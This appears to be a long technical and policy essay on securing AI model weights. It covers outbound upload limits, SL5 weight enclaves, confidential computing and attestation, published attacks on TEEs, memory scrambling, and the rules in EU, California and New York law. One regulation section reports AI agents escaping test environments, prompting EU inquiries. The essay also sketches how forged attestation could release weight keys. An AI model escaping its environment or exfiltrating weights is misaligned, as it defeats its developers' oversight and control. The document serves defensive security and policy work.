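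At that rate, leaking 2 TB of weights would take about 530 trillion tokens, or 33 trillion after 16-fold compression. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, roughly a dozen pages. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets can still leak, so the inference server shouldn't have access to any key that unlocks other copies of the weights.

### The SL5 standard

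A developer that stops serving the public can set a far stricter cap on outgoing data. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) design a network on that basis in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote the draft, version 0.1, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare.

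| Zone | What runs there | What can cross its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, inference and other work that needs direct access to protected weights | Tested and signed code going in, and a limited flow of results coming out |
| Rest of the SL5 network | Other experiments and less sensitive models | Encrypted traffic between the network's own sites |
| Outside world | Everything else | No network connection, and incoming data must pass screening in a separate staging area |

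Each weight enclave has to be in a single facility. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, so the limit holds even if an intruder compromises the software undetected. Data too large to send at that rate has to travel on encrypted physical media, and the key should travel separately.

Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can run inside the enclave to stay under the limit. Programs there can also reduce how much data leaves by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining thousands of results into a summary.

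The draft doesn't specify a limit. Each organisation has to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and Thiergart and colleagues list the choice of specific thresholds as an open question. Their main assumption is that the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If it isn't, they say, the organisation needs different controls.

If a model ran on this network, its developer couldn't sell access to it over the internet. The paper accepts this because it expects the most valuable use of such a model to be internal, especially if the model can carry out AI research with little human help.

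### Why training may have to stay at one site

Suppose two sites train the trillion-parameter model together. In the usual method, each site processes different data, calculates a correction for every weight, and exchanges these corrections with the other site after each step. At two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections is 2 TB, the same size as the weights. A cap low enough to stop the weights from leaving therefore also blocks the corrections.

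If the run has a million steps and lasts 100 days, a step takes 8.6 seconds. Each site would have to send 2 TB in that time, or nearly 1.9 terabits per second. At 1 MB/s, a single exchange would take 23 days.

Drives can carry the data, but not often enough for training across sites. A courier who takes five hours to deliver a 14 TB checkpoint moves data at an average of 6 Gbit/s, which is fine for an occasional transfer. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging corrections once a day as a speculative possibility for one kind of training. That would give the 100-day run 100 exchanges instead of a million, so the two copies of the model could diverge widely between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule.

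The draft leaves room to relax the rule if someone could show that long-distance links between enclaves are safe from attack by a state. It already requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between ordinary parts of the SL5 network, but even several such devices in a row may not be enough to protect the weights.

### Cost, research speed and the 2028 target

SL5 would be expensive because it requires shielded buildings, separate equipment and at least two authorised people in the secured areas at all times. The task force proposes preparing the slow parts now, so that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This would postpone the daily inconvenience, but the developer would still have to pay for construction up front and might never use the facilities.

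Research would also slow down because researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Someone studying a model's activations would have to wait for testing and signing after every change. Thiergart and colleagues reply that researchers and AI models could still run unreviewed experiments quickly in confined environments elsewhere on the network. That helps with experiments that don't need the protected weights, but interpretability work on the newest model usually needs them.

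A LessWrong reviewer of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* raises a different concern, that security strong enough to resist states could make joining an AI race feel safer. The reviewer still thinks preventing theft is probably worthwhile.

The authors say it is uncertain whether anyone can meet the 2028 or 2029 target. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and they describe reliable detection of malicious content in incoming data as an unsolved research problem. They thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, but note in the draft that being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

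The main argument for starting now is that nobody can add these measures at short notice. That is a good reason to order buildings and hardware early, but they still might not be ready in time. The accelerators may take longest, because chipmakers need years to develop new security features and current chips don't meet the draft's requirements for protecting weights in memory.

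## Protecting weights while they are loaded in memory

Encryption at rest stops protecting a file once a job opens it. Accelerators can compute at a useful speed only on plaintext, so an inference service has to decrypt all 2 TB of the trillion-parameter model's weights before it can answer a request. The weights pass through the host machine's memory and over the link to the GPUs, then stay in GPU memory while the service runs.

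An administrator with root access to the host can read the weights as they pass through it, and may be able to copy them from the GPUs later. The weights may also remain in GPU memory after the job ends, unless someone clears it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a raw copy of GPU memory is easy to interpret because common serving software stores the weights in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order.

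### Three parties

Suppose a hospital sends patient notes to a developer's model, which runs on GPUs rented from a cloud provider. The notes, the weights and the provider's machines all need protection, as in Guo and Tomlinson's "Trust Dilemma".

When a hospital sends notes to a developer's model running on a provider's servers, confidential computing can run the service inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to keep both the notes and the weights from the provider. The developer's software still has to read the notes, so the TEE doesn't hide them from the developer. The hospital can ask for an attestation showing which software will receive its notes, but this helps only if someone it trusts has examined that software. The provider can't scan for malware inside the TEE, so it has to restrict what the program can access from outside the TEE.

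### From launch to decryption

Suppose the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key in its own key service, outside the provider's control. The provider's machines have Intel processors with TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, and NVIDIA GPUs with a confidential mode. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

| Step | What happens | What the developer has to trust |
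|---|---|---|
| 1. Measured boot | The provider starts a virtual machine containing a loader and no secrets, and the CPU records a hash of that software | The CPU and its firmware |
| 2. CPU protection | The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never receives | Intel's design, and everyone who can touch the memory modules |
| 3. GPU protection | The GPU starts in confidential mode, blocks outside access to its memory and opens an encrypted session with the virtual machine | NVIDIA's hardware, firmware and driver |
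| 4. Attestation | The CPU and GPU each sign a report of what they are running | The manufacturers' signing systems and the secrecy of each chip's own key |
| 5. Check | The developer's key service compares the reports with its list of approved software, firmware and settings | The list and the people who can edit it |
| 6. Key release | The key service encrypts the data key so that only this virtual machine can read it | The key service |
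| 7. Decryption | The loader decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link | The developer's own serving software |

Google Project Zero (2022) describes sending secrets only after the check as a common workflow. The key service should also send a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The report should also include the virtual machine's public key. Otherwise, an attacker could pass along a genuine report and have the data key sent to a different machine.

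Attestation shows which software started, not whether that software is safe. If the approved inference server has a flaw that lets a caller read its memory, all seven steps succeed and the caller can still steal the weights.

Sources disagree about whether model weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they are. Jain and colleagues, and Yin and Wang (2026) in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that the weights are in plaintext behind access controls. The plaintext account is probably right. Both papers that support it cite the same detailed study of NVIDIA's design, and Yin and Wang measured GPU arithmetic at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. If the weights are in plaintext, someone who got past the access controls or probed the memory directly could read them.

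### What it costs in speed

*Hopper* and *Blackwell* are successive generations of NVIDIA GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier Hopper study that identified data transfer between CPU and GPU as an important source of delay. The Blackwell measurements agree, but the size of the loss varies enormously:

| GPUs | Workload | Loss of speed | Source |
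|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 (Hopper) | Serving a 27-billion-parameter model | 11% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 (Blackwell) | Online service with a capped request rate | 1% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 | Serving dense models at full load | 13–14% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 | Serving mixture-of-experts models at full load | 25–28% | Yin and Wang |
| One B200 (Blackwell) | Serving, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
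| One B200 | Serving, modified software | Usually under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Serving, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Serving, answers of 256 tokens | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training with 16-bit numbers | Steps take 11–13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, while a dense model uses all of them.)

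Most of the loss on a single GPU comes from many small exchanges with the CPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text:

$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

In confidential mode, throughput fell by a third from a baseline of 4.5 ms per step. Recording a whole step as one command removes nearly all of the added delay. Standard serving software copies each result back while the GPU starts its next step, but confidential mode makes the program wait for that copy. Moving the wait to a separate thread fixes this.

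Yin and Wang found a simpler remedy in turning off one scheduling option, which raised a B300's output in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 outside that mode. In their tests, the same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell GPU and 26% on the B300. The faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner but waits just as long for the CPU, so the relative loss could grow on later hardware unless the link between CPU and GPU improves.

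Loading slows down more. A 59 GiB model took 287 seconds to load with the default software and 8.4 seconds with the fastest loader. At those rates, loading 2 TB would take about two and a half hours with the default software and about four and a half minutes with the fastest loader.

Employees of confidential-computing companies wrote both papers, and Yin and Wang's results come mostly from single runs. A skilled team can reach the low figures, but a group that installs standard software should expect to lose more performance.

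### Several GPUs and several machines

When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the traffic between them. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this slowed collective exchanges by about 10%, which accounts for nearly all of the slowdown in training. If the result held at scale, a 100-day training run would take 111 to 113 days.

The papers' results may not hold for work spread over several machines, because neither paper measured it. Confidential mode on these GPUs blocks the usual direct transfer between a GPU and the network card, so data must go through the CPU's slower encrypted path. Jain and colleagues add that NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover traffic between racks. The largest protected group they list is NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. A run on 1,000 accelerators would need 14 such racks and separate encryption between them.

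A new standard, TDISP, should eventually let the GPU and network card exchange data directly with the protected virtual machine. The systems in these tests didn't support it yet.

Customers who share a group of GPUs must also trust the provider to divide it correctly. On Hopper, a customer who wanted several GPUs in confidential mode had to take the whole group. On a B300 system, the provider's Fabric Manager program can divide eight GPUs among customers. Yin and Wang ran two customers' virtual machines at once, and each could detect only its own two GPUs. But attestation doesn't cover the Fabric Manager program or the routing tables it writes, so a customer can't verify where its traffic could go.

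The trillion-parameter model would need all eight B300s for its weights alone. No other customer would then share those GPUs, which probably removes much of the risk, but the provider would still control the switches.

### The physical attacks of 2025

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the latest Intel and AMD server TEEs. The attack, announced in October 2025, requires physical access to the machine. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's system rated fully up to date. They could then sign an attestation report for any computer, including one with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU programs outside any TEE, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. On AMD's processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine.

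With attestation-based key release, an attacker who forges a report can get the developer's key service to send the data key to an ordinary machine. Whoever controls that machine could then decrypt a copy of the weights. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, the compromised server doesn't have to belong to the developer's provider.

Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on equipment, which RAND's weakest attacker could afford. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker would still need physical access to the server, which a malicious provider already has. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and a malicious provider already does.

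Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it. Intel acknowledges that the attack gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX, an older Intel TEE.

Intel and AMD both say that such attacks are out of scope for their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD does make exceptions, however, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for a different physical attack that the company also considers out of scope.

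This position is consistent with the chipmakers' technical documents, which leave physical security to the data centre's operator. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. A promise that doesn't protect against the operator's technicians is much weaker than "the provider can't read your weights".

The CPU's memory encryption, like XTS on a disk, always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn from repeated ciphertexts. A software update can't fix this, and Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change it on existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic, because Intel's consumer version of SGX varied its encryption with every write and Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons.

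The practical response to forged reports is to accept reports only from particular machines. Chuang and colleagues describe services that check whether a server is in a known data centre, or that list individual CPUs kept in secure places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines. A forged report from an unlisted CPU would fail the check, but the developer has to trust whoever guards the listed CPUs.

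### Attacks that need no physical access

Some recent attacks defeat protections that chipmakers claim to provide. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw called Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack exploited startup firmware that AMD's design explicitly treats as untrusted.

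*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. Each chip derives its attestation keys from this secret. A key service should refuse machines with outdated firmware, but updating a chip may not help if its root secret has already leaked.

### Accelerators and modules built to hold weights

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the accelerator to isolate its own memory. Current chips don't meet its standard for this. If the accelerator could also receive the data key and decrypt the weights itself, the decrypted weights would never appear in the host's memory, and an attack on the CPU's trusted execution environment would expose much less. The draft also requires the machine to be kept in a guarded weight enclave, so protection doesn't depend on the chip alone.

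In the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues, confidential computing came fourth in importance and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module would be specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse, like a hardware security module for a whole model.

A weight module would be harder to build than a hardware security module, which has only small calculations to do. If it sent 2 TB of plaintext to an ordinary GPU, it would protect very little, so it would have to contain the accelerator or connect to one that is equally well protected. That makes it a project for chipmakers, and a developer can't plan this year's security around it.

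### Scrambling GPU memory

CloakLM is a program for existing GPUs that makes stolen memory contents harder to interpret. It loads the model's layers in random order, scatters the weights across GPU memory in 2 MB pages, and can reshuffle the pages while the model runs. It also fills the spare capacity of the link between CPU and GPU with meaningless traffic, leaving an attacker less bandwidth to copy data out.

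Jain and colleagues tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters:

| Measure | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stored in unbroken order | 91–96% | 2% |
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 GB | Under 64 MB |
| Time to copy 48 GB over the link | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

In tests, text generation did not slow down, apart from a pause of about 1.5 seconds per GPU for each shuffle. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add 37 minutes for 2 TB unless the GPUs loaded their shares in parallel.

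CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy. An administrator who controls any of them could read the map of where each page went, so CloakLM does not protect against malicious administrators, the main reason for using a TEE. It is meant to defend against attacks from other customers' machines, other GPUs on the same network and people tapping the hardware. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy.

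The tests may also overstate how well CloakLM protects weights. The simulated attacker rebuilt the model by trying different page orders, and a better attacker might find clues in the weight values themselves. CloakLM is especially poorly suited to fine-tuned open-weight models, because their pages probably still resemble those of the public version. The link-tapping test was an emulation that used a small image-style classifier rather than a language model. CloakLM could make sense as an extra layer, since confidential mode leaves plaintext in GPU memory, but it isn't a substitute for encryption.

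### Are rented machines safe enough?

Supporters of confidential computing say it makes rented hardware acceptable for valuable weights. Sceptics reply that it only moves trust from the provider to chipmakers and physical guards.

The sceptics are right that a TEE moves trust, but moving it can greatly improve security. A cloud provider may have many engineers who can log in to a host remotely, while far fewer people can physically open a server, and cameras can monitor them. An outsider who breaks into the provider's control systems also gains remote access. If the TEE works, neither the remote engineers nor the outsider can read the weights, and a well-tuned service runs a few percent slower.

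As sceptics argue, confidential computing can fail when the provider is itself the attacker, or when a state recruits one of the provider's technicians. Such an attacker can control the host and physically access the hardware, which is what the TEE.fail attack requires. At SL4, RAND recommends combining confidential computing with physical security measures.

For the university group's fine-tuned model, a single rented GPU in confidential mode is probably a good choice, since the most likely thieves work remotely and using one GPU avoids the problems of shared GPU networks. For the developer's newest model, rented machines seem acceptable only if the developer can control who opens them. The developer's key service should accept only listed CPUs kept in a locked area, and the developer should remove a machine from the list before any repair and inspect it before relisting it.

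## What laws, standards and developers' own policies require

Few laws mention checkpoints, encryption keys or output limits. Most binding rules require a developer to have suitable security or to publish a description of its security. The details come from voluntary codes, technical guidance and the developer's own policies.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it protects | Level demanded | Who checks |
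|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The model and its physical infrastructure | "Adequate" | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that sign | Mainly unreleased weights | Stop insiders and non-state attackers | European Commission, largely from companies' own reports |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the biggest models | Unreleased weights | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | State attorney general |
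| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same | Much the same | State authorities |
| Data-protection law | Most organisations that hold personal data | Personal data | Appropriate to the risk | Data-protection and health regulators |
| NIST and RAND guidance | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Weights, data, pipelines | No minimum | Nobody |
| Company policies | The company | Mainly weights | Set by the company | Mainly the company |

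### Which models count

The AI Act's cybersecurity duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations qualifies. California's threshold is $10^{26}$, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

At six operations per parameter per token, training the trillion-parameter model takes

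$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{25}$$

The EU duty therefore covers it, but California's law doesn't, unless later fine-tuning adds enough computing to cross that law's threshold. The security part of the EU Code was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The university group with the fine-tuned open-weight model is almost certainly outside both laws and has to worry about its patient records instead.

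### The EU Code on stored weights

The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the Code of Practice of July 2025 matters more in practice. ASIS International notes that the Code's security requirement covers a model's entire lifecycle and is meant to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. That should include checkpoints from unfinished training runs.

Each company that signs sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, which is close to RAND's SL3. For unreleased weights, the Code then lists these measures:

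- a register of every device and location that stores a copy
- access controls on those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged one
- encryption in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keys kept in a tamper-resistant chip
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents
- confidential computing where appropriate
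- physical access limited to the staff who need it

Under the chapter published by the European Commission (2025), signatories can use other measures that achieve the same aims. They also accept that they will often need measures that are at least state of the art.

The register may be the most useful item, because a developer can't protect a checkpoint it has forgotten about. The decryption rule deals with another common gap, the plaintext copy that a job leaves on a node's local disk. But the list is mostly about weights, so a developer could follow all of it and still let every employee read the experiment-tracking server.

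Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission, though ITPro reports that Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the AI Act and has to show compliance some other way. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP.

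### What the Commission has asked

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding documents, testing models, ordering changes and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission has few staff for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that they concerned cybersecurity and physical protection, including how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't name the companies that received them.

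By 9 November every company had replied, and the Commission was still analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It had also just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that broke out of test environments over the summer, asking how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and what the companies had changed. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

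In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies, so it had still taken no official position on whether any developer adequately protects its weights.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The agents escaped during internal testing, and the Act has exemptions for research. The disagreement could also matter for stored weights, because a developer's most valuable checkpoints usually belong to unreleased models.

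### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers must follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer that honestly described weak protection in its framework, and provided exactly that, would probably comply, though it would take a commercial risk because customers and rivals can read the framework too. The EU Code likewise asks for only a "high-level description" of a company's processes, according to a comparison of the two by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

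SB 53 and the EU Code differ more on when developers must report theft. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A government could therefore copy a developer's newest model and use it secretly for years without triggering the reporting duty. Under the EU Code, the theft itself is a reportable breach.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, so a developer that already complies in California should have little to add to its storage systems. However, the Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

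### Personal and medical training data

Data-protection law is often stricter for a small research group than any AI law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk and gives encryption as an example. If the university group's 50,000 patient records leak, the group normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. It must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high.

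A research group that stores 50,000 patient records doesn't have to tell the patients about a theft if the thief can't read the data. That exemption should cover the theft of an encrypted disk without its key, but not the theft of a researcher's credential. Without detailed access logs, the group may have to assume that the thief read all 50,000 records.

The US health-privacy law HIPAA covers health providers, insurers and their contractors. Its Security Rule has traditionally made encryption of stored records "addressable", so an organisation can use an equivalent measure if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable. In January 2025, regulators proposed making encryption mandatory, with few exceptions.

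Fine-tuned weights may also be personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A group that fine-tunes a model on patient records would have to show that extracting a patient's details is very unlikely before treating the weights as anonymous.

### Guidance from NIST and RAND

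None of this guidance is binding. Each row of the table gives two controls for stored artefacts.

| Guidance | First control | Second control |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's overlays for AI systems | AC-06: give each program its own identity, limited to specific data and models | SC-28: protect information at rest |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | PR.DS-01: protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data | PR.DS-11: create, protect and test backups |
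| RAND's lifecycle list | MW.SSI-1: store weights on secure servers, not local devices | MW.ISM-2: keep a central inventory of production models |

NIST is extending the overlay approach it used for supercomputers to AI systems. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline for predictive AI, such as programs that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. Its advice on least privilege is good, and following it would produce something like the five separate identities on the trillion-parameter project. The outline lists SC-28, the control for protecting stored data, only among those NIST may include, and does not yet explain how to apply it.

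The outline's advice on exfiltration is poorly suited to a frontier developer. It suggests that theft may matter less during training, when ordinary IT measures may prevent it, but training a large model produces a new copy of the weights every hour. The outline also assumes NIST's moderate set of controls, though NIST asked reviewers whether that was the right choice.

NIST plans a separate overlay for AI developers, which should be more relevant. It hoped to publish the first drafts in the series by mid-2026 and finish in 2027, but on 20 October the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS that day, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

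The broader Cyber AI Profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use it. The two controls in the table come from that framework and are general enough to apply to a payroll database too. The profile is still a preliminary draft, but a legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat it as a benchmark for reasonable care.

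RAND's list is the most specific about weights, but its inventory covers only "production" models, so a developer that took the word literally would leave out its checkpoints. The EU Code's register is better on this point.

### What data-centre standards omit

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and several from NIST, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It found them sound for the environments they were written for, but not designed for this one:

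- They don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data.
- They assume that most traffic worth inspecting crosses the edge of the network. In a training cluster, most of it passes between accelerators, on links that have nowhere to put an inspection device.
- They pay too little attention to the small management computers built into servers, through which an intruder could take over a whole cluster.
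- They rarely require protection against signals that leak from equipment, except at classified sites.

The foundation recommends starting from NIST's high-impact set of controls, which is a step above the set in the January outline, and adding any controls it lacks. This seems right for the newest models but would be excessive for a university cluster that fine-tunes public models.

### What the companies promise

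Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old version required the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't protect them adequately. The new version drops that pledge and lists many of the company's security aims in a public roadmap, as goals rather than firm commitments. It also adds regular published reports on risk.

The change removes a penalty Anthropic had set itself for failing to protect its stored weights, but it doesn't remove any of the protections themselves. A security team asking for a costly delay now has less support from the company's written policy. Defenders of the change can reasonably argue that a company under competitive pressure might have broken the old promise anyway, and that RAND considered the highest level of security impossible for a company acting alone.

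OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for stronger security for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It lists least privilege, several layers of defence and independent audits, but does not commit to a RAND security level. In 2026, OpenAI tightened security most clearly in practice, by changing its research environment after the Hugging Face attack.

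Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. An outsider can compare these levels with a published list of measures, which makes this the easiest of the three promises to test. But the levels are only recommendations, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might therefore have less protection against a dishonest employee than one that greatly speeds up AI research.

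### How an outsider could know

All of these rules rely heavily on self-reporting by companies. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), criticises the AI Act for this and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims.

SB 53 allows developers to redact their frameworks to protect cybersecurity. Some details should stay private, because a list of unpatched servers or the threshold of an alarm for unusual traffic would help an attacker. Yet much of what developers keep private would probably be safe to publish. Two-party authorisation, for example, should still work when attackers know about it. A developer could also state how many people can copy the full weights, and when someone outside the company last tried to steal them, without naming those people or describing the route.

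| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate | Staff followed a set of controls on the systems examined | Other systems, and attacks the controls weren't meant to stop |
| Penetration test | A way in, if the testers find one | Flaws outside the testers' time, skill or permission |
| Embedded evaluators | How people actually work, including exceptions | Whatever staff keep from them |

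In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor describes and tests a company's controls, either on one date or over several months. ISO 27001 certification confirms that an organisation has a working system for managing security risks. The company largely chooses which systems each one covers. A developer could get a clean report on its public service while excluding the research cluster that holds every checkpoint, so a buyer should read the scope first.

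A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, is much harder to fake, but a typical one is small. Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks, whereas RAND's OC3 attackers are ten professionals working for several months. Four months of their work would be about 170 person-weeks, or 28 times as much. Passing a typical test is therefore only weak evidence that a system meets SL3, although failing one is strong evidence that it does not.

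Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside the company for months. They could follow a real request to copy a checkpoint, look for untracked copies and see whether approvers read what they approve. They are also new insiders with broad access, so they need the same narrow permissions as anyone else. They might become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. Specialists in testing what models can do may not be the right people to look for an open storage bucket.

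Of the three, embedded evaluators seem best suited to a developer's newest weights, if someone other than the developer can appoint them and they can publish a short verdict without the developer's approval. They should also be able to commission penetration tests on any system that worries them. For a cloud provider or a university cluster, a certificate with the right scope and a yearly penetration test are probably enough, and much cheaper.
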